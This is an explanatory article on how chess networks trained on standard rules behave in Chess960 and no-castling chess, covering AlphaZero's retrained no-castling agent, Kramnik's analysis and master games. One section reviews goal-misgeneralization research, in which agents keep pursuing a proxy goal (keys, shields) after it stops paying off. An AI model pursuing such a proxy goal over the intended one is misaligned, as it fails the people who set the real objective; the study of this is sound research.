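# Standard-chess networks in Chess960, no-castling chess and other rule variants

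## What a chess network learns and what a rule change takes away

Chess programs now rely on neural networks trained on millions of positions, most of them from standard chess. The networks learn habits that suit its single starting arrangement and fixed rules, such as castling early or opening with certain pawns. Some chess variants ban castling, others shuffle the pieces on the back rank, and others change how a player wins. Many standard-chess networks can run on a variant without further training, so researchers can test which habits persist and whether they still help.

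### Policy, value and search

Most chess networks turn a position into two kinds of output. The policy network gives each legal move a probability before any calculation, and the value network estimates the expected result of the game. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, does both with a single network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write it as

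(p, v) = f_θ(s)

where s is the position, θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, p is the list of move probabilities (AlphaZero's *prior*) and v is a number between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win.

Search is the calculation of future moves. AlphaZero's version, Monte Carlo tree search, simulates lines of play from the current position. At each step it picks a move with a high prior probability, a good average value so far and few earlier visits. When a line reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated, the network computes p and v for it, and the search includes v in the averages of the moves that led there. After several hundred simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits.

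AlphaZero begins with random weights and plays against itself. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here (z − v)² compares the predicted result v with the actual result z, and c‖θ‖² keeps the weights small. The term −πᵀ log p compares the prior p with π, the move probabilities that come out of the search. Search may need 800 simulations to find that a quiet bishop move is best. This term trains the network to give that move a high probability before any search, and the next search starts from the improved prior. In the 2017 experiment, this cycle of search and training ran for 44 million games of chess.

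Machine-learning researchers call this kind of compression distillation. A network learns to reproduce in one pass what a slower process worked out. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) distilled Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, without self-play. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish rate every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on the resulting 15.3 billion ratings. Some of the networks learned to predict the value of a position, some the value of a move, and some Stockfish's best move. Each gives a search-free policy, which picks its move without looking through future lines. The small evaluation network inside Stockfish 16 (an NNUE) itself learned from an earlier Stockfish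 that used human rules of thumb. A standard-chess judgement about king safety could therefore be copied several times before it reaches the transformer.

How much search adds shows up in Elo ratings, the usual scale of playing strength. Only differences between ratings matter. Counting a draw as half a point, player A's expected score per game against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

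so equal players expect 0.5, a player 100 points stronger expects about 0.64, and a player 400 points stronger about 0.91. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, AlphaZero rated 1777 with its policy network alone, 1992 with its value network alone and 2470 with 400 search simulations. Leela Chess Zero, an open project that builds on AlphaZero's design, rated 2292, 2418 and 2858 in the same three modes. The first glance is already good chess, and search is still worth some 570 to 690 points on top of it.

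Elo ratings need careful interpretation when the rules change. A rating depends on the pool of opponents. On Lichess, the largest transformer was rated 2299 against bots and 2895 against humans. Silver and colleagues point out that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in high-level chess. A variant with fewer draws may therefore widen the rating gap between two players even if neither player's strength has changed.

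### Castling, and how a network comes to rate it

Castling is the only move in chess that moves two pieces at once. White's king starts on e1 and its rooks on a1 and h1, where the letter is the file (a to h, from White's left) and the number is the rank (1 to 8, from White's side). Castling kingside puts the king on g1 and the h1 rook on f1, and castling queenside puts the king on c1 and the a1 rook on d1. The king and the castling rook must not have moved before, the squares between them must be empty, and the king may not start on, cross or land on a square that an enemy piece attacks.

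Castling is usually useful because the centre of the board tends to open up early, which exposes a king on e1 to attack. It moves the king to a sheltered corner and brings a rook towards the middle in one turn. Where castling is unavailable, a player can still get the king to safety with ordinary king and rook moves (called artificial castling), but that takes several turns. Castling can waste a move if the opponent has no way to attack a king in the centre, and sometimes the rook is more useful near the edge.

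A network can learn to rate a castled king highly without working through any of this. Suppose that early in self-play the side that castles wins slightly more often. The result term in the loss raises v for positions with a king on g1 behind its pawns. Search relies on v, so it visits castling more. π then shifts towards castling and p follows, so the next batch of games contains more of it. The weights don't have to store the reason castling helps, only some feature that predicts results. That feature might track real danger to the king, or little more than the pattern of a king on g1 with three pawns in front. In standard chess the two usually occur together.

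McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied when such features appear by trying to predict AlphaZero's value output from a set of human chess concepts at successive stages of training. Material (the count of pieces) dominated early on, and king safety became an important predictor only relatively late. They caution that their method detects correlation, not cause, so it can't show which of the two features the network uses. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a position in which AlphaZero leaves its king in the centre, whereas human players tend to bring the king to safety as soon as they can. This is at least some evidence against a blunt rule of "castle whenever possible".

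### Means and ends

Something has instrumental value if it is worth having as a means to something else, and intrinsic value if its worth no longer depends on that. In chess, winning is the end and castling is a means. For a network, we have to draw this distinction from its outputs and moves. Castling would have acquired something like intrinsic value if the network kept favoring a castled king, or the moves that prepare one, in positions where they do not help it win.

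Research on *goal misgeneralization* deals with the same possibility in other games. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) applies the term to an agent that scores badly in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward from the one it trained on. The formal definition compares the probability that the agent's behaviour comes from something pursuing a reward, p_agt, with the probability that it comes from a fixed device with no goal, p_dev. Goal misgeneralization requires both low reward and p_agt > p_dev on average. An agent that gets stuck or flails about has a capability failure instead.

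One of their experiments resembles the castling case. An agent moved through mazes collecting keys to open chests, and it was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth fetching. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless.

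*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the system must be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that brief further training would get it to do so. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to have a "desire". In the paper's example, an agent gains points for apples, loses them to monsters, and can pick up shields, which earn no points but protect it. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept gathering shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes experienced stretches without monsters and did not have this problem.

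A ban on castling removes an easy way to shelter the king but leaves the threats against it. The king still needs shelter, perhaps more than before. A network that still values a sheltered king may therefore be entirely right, but it is probably a mistake for it to keep spending moves preparing to castle.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a training situation proxy non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal is also optimal for the true one. Such situations give no training signal against the substitute. Standard chess has many positions that do distinguish the two goals, because castling runs into an attack or loses a piece, and these should teach a network not to castle regardless of the consequences. But it has almost no positions in which all the pieces stand on their home squares and neither side can ever castle, so standard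 training barely tests how much a network should value the usual preparations for castling in such positions.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that Langosco and colleagues formalize goal-directedness but never specify how low "low reward" has to be to count as failure. In chess, an agent's score can be judged against that of an agent that learned the new rules from the start.

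### Where a program keeps its rules

A chess program holds knowledge of the rules in its code, its network's input and its network's weights. The move generator is ordinary code that lists the legal moves. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero's search also uses this code to simulate future positions and recognize the end of a game. The network's input includes some rule information, such as four on/off channels for whether each side may still castle on each wing. The weights encode everything else that depends on the rules, such as how much a move or a position is worth.

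Banning castling in the move generator is easy and stops the program from castling, but it doesn't change the network's weights. AlphaZero sets the probability of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. In a hypothetical position with three moves, the policy gives 0.8 to castling, 0.1 to a bishop move and 0.1 to a pawn move. With castling removed, the other two get 0.5 each. If the bishop move got its 0.1 because it prepares castling on the other wing, it still gets as much as the pawn move, even though that castling is now illegal too.

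The same numbers illustrate a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. The entropy of a set of move probabilities is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, turn it into an effective number of moves, m = exp(H), the number of equally likely moves that would be just as varied. Three moves at one third each give H = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and m = 3. If one move takes all the probability, H = 0 and m = 1. The split of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 gives H ≈ 0.64 and m ≈ 1.9, while the rescaled pair gives m = 2. Removing a legal move has widened the spread slightly, because that move had been taking most of the probability. The measure carries no information about whether the moves are any good.

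One can also switch off the castling channels in the input to indicate that neither side can castle. The network's training games contain many positions without castling rights, but mostly ones where the kings have already castled or moved. They contain no positions like the starting position with all four channels off, so the network has to extrapolate.

Search corrects some of the network's errors under the new rules. It applies those rules to every simulated move and correctly scores any checkmate or draw it reaches. Most lines stop well before that, however, and their final positions are evaluated by the old value network. Silver and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo tree search tolerates network errors well because it averages over many positions and the errors tend to cancel. The alpha-beta search in engines such as Stockfish instead passes the largest error up to the move decision.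 Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but it does not remove a consistent error, such as overrating every castled king.

### Chess960

Chess960, or Fischer Random Chess, keeps castling but changes where the pieces start. Bobby Fischer, a former world champion, introduced it in 1996 to make memorized openings useless. The pawns start on their usual squares, and White's back rank is drawn at random, with the bishops on opposite-coloured squares and the king between the rooks. Black's pieces mirror White's. There are 4 × 4 ways to place the bishops, then 6 squares for the queen and 10 pairs of squares for the knights. The king and rooks fill the last three squares, with the king in the middle. This gives 16 × 6 × 10 = 960 arrangements, including the standard one. In double Chess960, each side draws its own arrangement, which gives 921,600 combinations.

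In Chess960, castling puts the king and rook on the standard squares wherever they begin. Castling towards the a-file puts the king on the c-file and the rook on the d-file, and castling towards the h-file puts the king on the g-file and the rook on the f-file. A king on b1 may therefore travel five squares to g1, and a king that starts on g1 stays there while the rook jumps over it from h1 to f1. Every square that either piece crosses or lands on must be empty except for the castling king and rook, and the usual rules about attacked squares and earlier moves apply.

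Castling in Chess960 puts the king and rook on squares familiar to a standard-chess network, but the preparation for it is unfamiliar. In standard chess, moving the knight from g1 and the bishop from f1 clears the way to castle kingside. In Chess960, other pieces may start on those squares, and the same moves may achieve something else or nothing.

### Why a habit might survive

A transferred network, one trained on standard chess and run on a variant without further training, may keep a habit from standard chess. The habit may still be useful under the new rules, or it may be one weakness among many in a network that plays unfamiliar positions badly. The network could also be assigning value for its own sake to something that was only a means to winning in standard chess, and this is the explanation that bears on intrinsic value. Four observations help to distinguish these explanations.

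| Observation | The habit still pays | The network is weak in general | The network credits the old means for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent retrained under the new rules | keeps the habit | may keep or drop it | drops it |
| Points lost | none from the habit | spread over all kinds of position | concentrated where the habit shapes play |
| Value output | high, and results bear it out | wrong in both directions | too high wherever the old means is present |
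| Adding search | keeps the habit | removes errors of many kinds | removes it only if the value network does not share it |

A retrained agent is an AlphaZero agent that learned a variant from scratch under its own rules, as in the study by Tomašev and colleagues. A carried-over habit is one that the transferred network keeps and the retrained agent drops. Such a habit need not be a mistake, since two strong agents may prefer different first moves of equal worth, so one has to check whether it loses points. An overall drop in Elo does not show this, because general weakness would explain the drop equally well. Some general weakness is likely: *Learning to Play*, a 2026 textbook, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play the board game Go well, and a new castling rule is a much smaller change in the same direction. The cleaner test holds the network and its opponents fixed and varies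 only whether the network follows the habit.

Policy and value need separate checks because they can learn different things. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a coin that always lay against a wall at the right-hand end of a level. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went through it in all 114 trials in which it reached it, although its own value output was highest just before the wall. A chess policy might likewise keep giving high probability to moves that prepare for castling, even though the value network gives the resulting positions low values. In that case, even a shallow search should discard those moves.

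If the value network shares the bias, deeper search may not help and could make play worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the general point that an agent with a biased reward model will plan more competently towards the wrong goal if it gets better at predicting how the world responds. A habit that survives deep search is therefore either sound chess or a fault in the evaluation, and game results are needed to tell which.

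Even with all four observations, it may be hard to tell a goal failure from a capability failure. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that this is often the case in practice, since pursuing the wrong goal can itself make a system incompetent. For example, a chess network that spends three moves preparing to castle in a game without castling falls behind in development, and then has to play from a worse and probably unfamiliar position.

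## AlphaZero retrained without castling

An agent that never learned the old rules gives the clearest view of what a rule change rewards. Tomašev and two colleagues at DeepMind worked with Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, to train such an agent for chess without castling. Kramnik wanted a small rule change that would make memorized openings less important in top-level chess. *AlphaZero Vladimir Kramnik and reinventing chess*, a chess24 news article about the study, traces the idea to a 2011 press conference where he suggested banning castling before the tenth move. In his own 2019 article, *Kramnik And AlphaZero*, he recommended a complete ban.

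### How the agents trained and played

The researchers trained one agent for standard chess and one for each of nine rule changes. Each agent started with random weights and trained for 1 million steps on batches of 4,096 positions, using 800 search simulations per move in its training games. To vary these games, the researchers added random noise to the prior before each search and chose the first 30 half-moves (15 per side) at random, favoring those the search had visited most.

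After training, each agent played 10,000 games against itself at one second a move and 1,000 at one minute a move. AlphaZero tends to repeat the same games when it always plays its top choice, so the researchers again chose the first 20 half-moves at random, weighted by search visits. After that, the agent always played its top choice.

The no-castling agent and the standard agent never played each other, and neither played an outside opponent of known strength. The study therefore has no direct measure of either agent's strength. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this but think it reasonable to assume the agents are similarly strong, because the rule changes are small. The study's journal version, *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* (2022), makes the same assumption. Kramnik, a grandmaster, also reviewed many of the games and judged the quality of play. His review could reveal gross weakness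 but not a difference of 50 Elo.

The study did not include a no-castling match between the retrained agent and a copy of AlphaZero trained only on standard chess. This omission matters more for the question of carried-over habits. Without the match, the study can show that an agent trained without castling plays differently, but not how many points the standard agent's habits lose under these rules.

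### Fewer draws, and a slightly better score for White

The effect of a castling ban was hard to predict. Kings would be more exposed, which might lead to more attacks and more decisive games. But the ban could also have made chess duller, because players usually castle before they attack, and a player whose king is stuck in the centre has good reason to be careful.

In self-play, the share of draws fell and White scored a little better, again with a draw as half a point:

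| | End of training | One second a move | One minute a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 54.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| No castling | 55.7% | 53.3% | 51.3% |

The gap of 1.5 percentage points at one second a move is probably real, because with 10,000 games under each set of rules, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is at most 0.7 points. The gap of 0.5 points at one minute a move could easily be chance. There are only 1,000 games under each set of rules at that speed, and even if nine in ten were draws, which would make the scores less noisy, the standard error would still be about 0.7 points.

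Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in standard chess in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*. They had strength-limited versions of Stockfish play themselves from ten first moves, with 290 games per move at each strength. The best-scoring move changed from one strength to another, but they found no reliable evidence that the moves' relative merits depended on strength. In their simulations with 290 games per move, the top-scoring move was truly the best of the ten only about 44% of the time.

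The evidence on draws is stronger. For each variant, Tomašev and colleagues treated the true chances of a win, draw and loss for White as unknown and started with every combination equally plausible. After counting the games, their estimate of the three chances follows a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over probabilities that add up to 1):

p(π | games) = Dir(n_win + 1, n_draw + 1, n_lose + 1)

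*Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* compares two variants by sampling a draw rate for each many times and counting how often one is lower than the other. By this method, the probability that no-castling chess has a lower draw rate than standard chess is at least 99.9% at one second a move and at least 87% at one minute a move. No-castling chess ranks among the four most decisive of the variants at both speeds. Even in the most decisive variant, as chess24 points out, a draw is still the most likely result.

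Fewer draws can raise White's score without making the first move any more valuable. White's score is

e = P(win) + ½P(draw) = ½ + ½(P(win) − P(loss))

If White wins 6% of games, loses 4% and draws the rest, it scores 51%. If the share of decisive games doubles and White still wins three in five of them, it wins 12%, loses 8% and scores 52%. Some of White's gain without castling may likewise come from more games being decisive.

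Tomašev and colleagues attribute the lower draw rate to the difficulty of getting the king to safety. Kramnik adds that initiative, active pieces and attack count for more when neither king has a good shelter, so both sides often attack at once. But a weaker agent would also draw less. In the Stockfish games of Flick and colleagues, draws rose from 1.1% at the lowest strength setting to 16.2% at the highest, and in the AlphaZero study they became more common in every variant when the agents had longer to think. If the no-castling agent had learned its game less thoroughly than the standard agent, that alone would lower its draw rate. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since agents with identical training drew more often than the standard agent under some of the other new rules. But without a measure of the agents' strength, one can't say how much of the drop comes from exposed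 kings.

### How the king walks to safety

The study also gives a main line for each of three first moves. The researchers fixed the first move, and the no-castling agent then played 20 moves for both sides, at about one minute a move. Each line is one of several continuations that the agent rated highly, so the details could have been different.

In chess notation, K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight, and a move without a capital letter is a pawn move. For example, Kf1 moves the king to f1, and h4 moves a pawn to h4. Three dots mark a move by Black, x marks a capture, + marks a check, and O-O means kingside castling.

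| First move | White's king | Black's king | Advance of the h-pawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. d4 | Kf1 (move 8), Kg2 (move 18) | stays on e8 | h4 (move 10) |
| 1. e4 | stays on e1 | ...Kf8 (move 15), ...Kg7 (move 16) | ...h5 (move 14) |
| 1. c4 | Kf1 (move 20) | ...Kf8 (move 9), ...Kg8 (move 14), ...Kg7 (move 18) | h4 and ...h5 (move 13) |

After 1. d4, White develops the bishop from f1 to g2 on move 7, and under standard rules could castle on the next turn. The no-castling agent plays Kf1 instead, which leaves the king between the rook on h1 and the rest of White's pieces. Two moves later White plays h4, which lets the rook use h2 and h3. The king stays on f1 for ten moves, until the bishop has left g2, and then moves there. Once the queen leaves the back rank on move 19, White's rooks on c1 and h1 protect each other, which castling normally helps to achieve. Black's king stays on e8 for all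 20 moves, and Black moves the rook from h8 to g8, where kingside castling would have put the king.

After 1. e4, Black walks the king to g7. Black recaptures on f6 with the g-pawn, which leaves g7 empty, then plays ...h5 and moves the king to f8 and g7 on consecutive turns. This clears the back rank for the rook on h8, which goes to d8 on move 19. Castling would have achieved the same thing in one turn instead of three. By move 20 Black is two pawns down but has active pieces, while White's king is still on e1. This fits Kramnik's remark about initiative rather well.

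After 1. c4, Black's king moves earliest relative to White's. It goes to f8 on move 9, although no immediate threat forces it to move, while White doesn't play Kf1 until move 20. A bishop check on move 14 drives Black's king to g8, where castling would have put it, but the rook is still behind it on h8. When a trade on f6 again opens g7, the king moves there and frees the rook.

Each time a king first leaves its home square in these lines, it could have castled kingside under standard rules. The agent is plainly playing for something similar to what castling provides, and uses extra turns to get it. But this does not seem urgent, since in two of the lines one king stays in the centre for all 20 moves. Kramnik considers it an open question whether human players should move the king out of the centre as soon as possible or first develop their pieces and take central space.

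The h-pawn advances partly serve to bring out the rook. A king that walks to f1 or g1 instead of castling shuts the rook into the corner, and the rook can get out either up the h-file or along the back rank once the king has moved to the second rank. The published sample games show both routes. In one, White's rook goes from h1 to h3 on move 17 and then captures a rook on c3, while Black moves the king to e7 and the h8 rook to d8. In another, White's king reaches f2 and the h1 rook goes to d1, while Black plays ...h5 and ...Rh6. The researchers drew the first ten moves of these games at random from the agent's likely choices, but all these rook moves came later, when it was playing its best.

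The kings' shelters look untidy by standard-chess standards. None of the kings is on g1 or g8 behind three unmoved pawns. White's king on g2 is sheltered by pawns on f2, g3 and h4. Black's king on g7 has two pawns on the f-file, one on h5 and no g-pawn. A network that had learned to recognize king safety by the usual castled pattern could underrate these positions, even if it gave king safety a sensible weight in general.

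Castling also affects which pawns a player wants to move. In standard chess, 1. f4 is a minor opening, and Kramnik calls it "not a great idea". Without castling, he thinks it might become one of White's better first moves because it makes room for the king on f2. White can bring the knight to f3, play g3 and put the bishop on g2. The king then moves to f2, the rook moves from h1 to f1, and the king moves to g1. This puts the king and rook where castling would have put them, but takes three turns instead of one. With the f-pawn still on f2, White would need another route, such as Kramnik's alternative of Ke2, Re1 and Kf1.

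1. f4 still has its usual drawback of opening diagonals towards White's king. Kramnik's case for the move is an expert's suggestion, and the study doesn't publish a score for it or a main line that begins with it.

### The Berlin Defence disappears

The castling ban most visibly hurts the Berlin Defence, one of Black's most solid answers to 1. e4 in standard chess. It arises after 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 Nf6. Black's last move attacks White's pawn on e4, and White's main reply is to ignore the attack and castle.

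In the line that standard AlphaZero favors, Black takes the pawn with 4...Nxe4. White, who has just castled, moves the rook from f1 to e1 to attack the knight. The knight retreats, White wins back a pawn on e5, and after some exchanges White's rook faces Black's king on the open e-file with only a bishop between them. Black castles on move 8, which takes the king off the e-file to safety. The position is close to equal and often ends in a draw.

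Without castling, the sequence that made the opening so reliable no longer exists. White has no rook ready for e1 on move 5, because it is still on h1 with the king in its way, and Black cannot castle later to get the king off the e-file quickly. The moves up to 3...Nf6 are still legal, and Black might still be fine after them. The agent for a variant in which stalemate counts as a win, where both sides can still castle, keeps the same Berlin line as its main line after 1. e4, so a rule change alone does not eliminate the opening.

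Kramnik played the Berlin as Black against Garry Kasparov in their 2000 world championship match and drew all four games where he used it. Those games followed a different branch, in which the players exchange queens early and Black loses the right to castle by recapturing on d8 with the king. Chess engines of the 1990s rated that endgame at about +1 for White, roughly a pawn's advantage. Kramnik thought Black's only real problem was the lost right to castle and the difficulty of connecting the rooks, and he trusted his own judgement. Modern engines rate most of the resulting positions as equal. The older engines may have penalised Black too heavily for an uncastled king in a position without queens, although Kramnik's account doesn't identify that as the cause of their error.

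The loss of the Berlin also shows up in the agents' priors. The prior probability of a whole sequence of positions s₁, s₂, ..., s_t is the product of the move probabilities along the way:

p(s) = p(s₁ | s₀) × p(s₂ | s₁) × ... × p(s_t | s_{t−1})

Twenty half-moves that each have a probability of 0.9 give −ln p(s) ≈ 2.1, while twenty that each have a probability of 0.3 give about 24.1. The entropy of the opening is the average of −ln p(s) over sequences drawn from the prior, in units called nats. Tomašev and colleagues estimated it from 10,000 sampled sequences and compared the 20 half-moves after 1. e4 with those after 1. Nf3. As with single moves, the exponential of the entropy gives an equivalent number of equally likely lines:

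| | Standard chess | No castling |
|---|---|---|
| After 1. e4 | 23.72 nats (2.00 × 10¹⁰ lines) | 27.42 nats (8.10 × 10¹¹ lines) |
| After 1. Nf3 | 29.54 nats (6.75 × 10¹² lines) | 28.40 nats (2.16 × 10¹² lines) |

Banning castling multiplies the equivalent number of lines after 1. e4 by about 40 over 20 half-moves, though this is an increase from only about 3.3 equally likely choices per half-move to 3.9. After 1. Nf3, the number of lines drops to about a third, or from 4.4 choices per half-move to 4.1. Play after 1. e4 is far narrower than after 1. Nf3 in standard chess, but nearly as broad without castling.

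The researchers plotted how probable the sampled sequences were. For the standard agent, the plot after 1. e4 had a separate spike of very likely sequences, which followed the Berlin line. There was no such spike after 1. Nf3.

The wider choice after 1. e4 could mean that Black has several good defences where one used to dominate, or that no defence fully neutralizes White's advantage and AlphaZero chooses among several imperfect ones. Tomašev and colleagues mention both explanations, and entropy can't distinguish between them. White's slightly higher score without castling gives some support to the second, but that score is an average over all openings.

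The gain in variety from banning castling seems to come mostly after 1. e4, rather than across chess in general. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* states that both sides can expect at least one more plausible move on each of the first 20 half-moves. That is hard to reconcile with the fall after 1. Nf3, or with the entropy of the first 20 half-moves from the starting position, which falls from 28.58 nats in standard chess to 27.65 without castling, the lowest of any variant in the study. The two measures average differently, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the more decisive variants demand more precise play and so leave fewer plausible moves at each turn.

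The size of the effect may also depend partly on the random seed used in training. McGrath and colleagues compared four standard AlphaZero training runs with different seeds and found that each settled on either the Berlin or 3...a6, the reply that human players choose most often. A strong preference for the Berlin is therefore partly due to chance. If the standard agent in the no-castling study had come from a run that preferred 3...a6, its entropy after 1. e4 might have been higher, and the rise from 23.72 to 27.42 nats smaller. The Berlin line fails without castling for a reason that doesn't depend on the seed.

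### Openings that survive the ban

Much of the no-castling agent's opening play would be familiar to a player of standard chess. After 1. e4, its main line is the Sveshnikov, a well-known branch of the Sicilian Defence (1...c5). Black's pawn takes two moves to reach e5 and White's bishop takes two to reach g5, instead of the usual one each. The other moves match, and after move 11 the board is identical to one that grandmasters have reached many times under standard rules. Black usually castles soon afterwards in standard chess, but here Black regroups a knight, lets White damage the pawns in front of the king, and then starts moving the king.

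The 1. d4 line is similar. After seven moves by White and six by Black, it reaches the standard position of the Tarrasch Defence, in which Black accepts a somewhat exposed pawn on d5 in return for active pieces. White would normally castle around this point, but the retrained agent plays Kf1 on move 8.

The retrained agent was never trained on standard games, so these moves can't be leftovers from castling chess. Both openings delay castling long enough for much of the usual theory to make sense without it, whereas the Berlin needs White to castle on move 4. If a transferred network plays the Sveshnikov in a no-castling game, it is following a habit from standard chess that still fits the new rules, at least until the point where it would normally castle.

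The ban does not hurt all openings equally. Tomašev and colleagues also had the agents start from four openings that standard theory regards as slightly dubious, with 1,000 games for each at one second a move:

- In the Dutch Defence (1. d4 f5), White did no better without castling than in standard chess.
- The Chigorin Defence (1. d4 d5 2. c4 Nc6) became harder for Black to hold.
- The Alekhine Defence (1. e4 Nf6) became less sound, with a large rise in decisive games.
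- The King's Gambit (1. e4 e5 2. f4) still favored Black, though White's winning chances were somewhat better than in standard chess.

Kramnik's argument for 1. f4 may also apply to the Dutch and the King's Gambit, since in both a player advances the f-pawn early and so leaves a square free for the king. The study doesn't test that explanation, and more decisive play could improve White's winning chances in the King's Gambit even if the king's new route made no difference. The 1,000 games are also less varied than their number suggests. The agents always played their best move, and the games differed only because parallel parts of the search finished in a slightly different order each time, so the results mostly describe how one preferred continuation turns out.

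According to Kramnik, the principles of development and king safety still hold, and late middlegames and endgames keep their usual patterns, but most specific opening variations stop working because they include castling. The main lines support him on king safety. A standard-trained network would therefore have to unlearn fairly little: its reliance on securing the king in one move, the usual placement of the king and its pawns, and openings such as the Berlin that depend on castling at a particular moment.

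## Players and engines trained on standard chess in games without castling

Human masters have to make the same adjustment as a transferred network, because they learned chess from thousands of games with castling. Unlike a network with fixed weights, they know that the rule has changed and can think about the consequences. Tomašev and colleagues compared the moves in two master games played without castling with the choices of the retrained no-castling agent, a comparison that so far has not been made for engine games.

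Both are blitz games from a knock-out tournament in Chennai, India, in January 2020, a month after Luke McShane and Gawain Jones played the first grandmaster match without castling. Thirteen young Indian players with an average rating of 2457 played in the tournament, at a training camp led by Kramnik and the grandmaster Boris Gelfand. Each player had five minutes per game plus three seconds a move (Shah, 2020, *The first ever no-castling chess tournament results in 89 decisive games*).

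### Kalyan against Gukesh

Arjun Kalyan and D. Gukesh, who won the world title in 2024, began with 1. d4 d5 2. c4 c6 3. Nc3 Nf6 4. Nf3. In standard chess, this last move brings a knight towards the centre and helps clear the way to castle. Without castling, its drawback is that the knight blocks White's f-pawn. The retrained agent chooses 4. e3 instead. In its line, the knight goes to e2, the f-pawn moves to f3 on move 8 and the king reaches f2 on move 10. The king then has pawns around it on e3, f3 and g2, and the h1 rook can move to d1.

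This doesn't make Nf3 a bad move in general. The retrained agent plays it on move 5 of its own main line after 1. d4, and the king later shelters on g2. In Kalyan's game, 4. Nf3 gives up a useful shelter too early by the agent's evaluation.

Both players then developed their pieces much as they would in standard chess, where Black would usually castle soon after 7. b3. Gukesh played 7...b6 to make room for a bishop on b7, but the move gave White the upper hand. The agent would have prepared to move the king with 7...h5, followed by ...Kf8 and ...Kg8.

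Three moves later, Kalyan also waited too long to move his king, pushing a pawn to e4 to open the centre while the king was still on e1. This plan is common in standard chess, where White has either castled already or can do so on the next turn. The agent chose 10. Kf1. In its continuation, Black's king moves to f8, both sides advance their h-pawns and bring their rooks out to h3 and h6, and White keeps a large advantage.

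Moving the king at the first opportunity wouldn't have solved the problem either. Gukesh opened the centre further with 13...c5 although his king was still on e8, and the agent rated the position as winning for White. Kalyan now played Kf1, but this time he should have played 14. d5 instead. Tomašev and colleagues consider deciding when to move the king one of the main difficulties of no-castling chess. A king walk takes several moves and can follow several routes, so timing it is harder than deciding when to castle.

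On move 18, Kalyan sacrificed a bishop on f5 to open lines towards Black's king. Shah thinks Black would have been better under standard rules, because he could have castled and then saved his attacked knight. Gukesh lost only partly because his king was exposed. The advantage had changed hands several times, and the agent's analysis suggests that Black might still have held until he made a mistake on move 22. Kalyan may have chosen 10. e4 partly because a draw in this tie-break would have eliminated him.

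### Gelfand against Kramnik

Kramnik and Gelfand played two exhibition games alongside the tournament. Tomašev and colleagues discuss one of them, which began 1. f4 h5. Gelfand, playing White, opened with a move Kramnik had suggested because it makes room for the king on f2. Kramnik's reply would look strange in standard chess, because it does little for development and weakens the side where Black usually castles. Without castling, it gives the h8 rook a way out. The rook reached h6 on move 22 and e6 on move 23, and Kramnik won.

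Gelfand's 4. b3, by contrast, is an ordinary standard-chess move that prepares to put a bishop on b2. The agent rates the resulting position as slightly better for Black. In its line, both kings soon start walking and reach g1 and g8 on move 9. Tomašev and colleagues don't explain what is wrong with 4. b3 or name a better move. It may be weak because it delays the king's walk, or for a reason unrelated to castling.

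Kramnik had studied many of the retrained agent's games, so his 1...h5 doesn't show how a player trained only on standard chess would adapt. Even he was sometimes slow to move his king, as when he played 12...d6 where the agent would have put the king on e7.

Tomašev and colleagues chose these games to illustrate new patterns, so they can't show how often masters make such errors. The study also doesn't report what the standard AlphaZero agent would have played in the same positions. The evidence that 4. Nf3 is a carried-over habit therefore comes from human opening practice, not from a comparison of the two agents.

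### Decisive games in Chennai and Dortmund

Shah counted 24 decisive games out of 27 in Chennai, which gives the 89% that Tomašev and colleagues cite. The match scores in ChessBase India's *The first ever no-castling tournament* add up to four draws rather than three, so the share of decisive games was probably 85%.

Either figure is high, but the castling ban is only one possible cause. Commenters on Shah's report pointed out that blitz also produces many decisive games under standard rules, and that the players were young, eager to fight and inexperienced in the variant. A blunder in time trouble decided the first game of the final. The same players didn't play a standard blitz tournament for comparison.

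Slower games give a more mixed picture. In Dortmund, Germany, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat Kramnik 2.5–1.5 in a four-game match (Doggers, 2021, *Anand Beats Kramnik In No Castling Match*). The organizers then held four-player tournaments in 2022 and 2023, in which everyone played everyone else twice. The 2022 count below follows from the scores and last-round results in two ChessBase India articles, *Dmitrij Kollars is the winner of NC World Masters 2022* and *Vishy Anand gains sole lead at NC World Masters 2022* (both 2022), and the 2023 count comes from the final standings in ChessBase India's *Sportland NRW Cup 2023* (2023). The last row is a standard-chess tournament from the 2021 festival, calculated from Doggers's results table.

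| Event | Games | Decisive |
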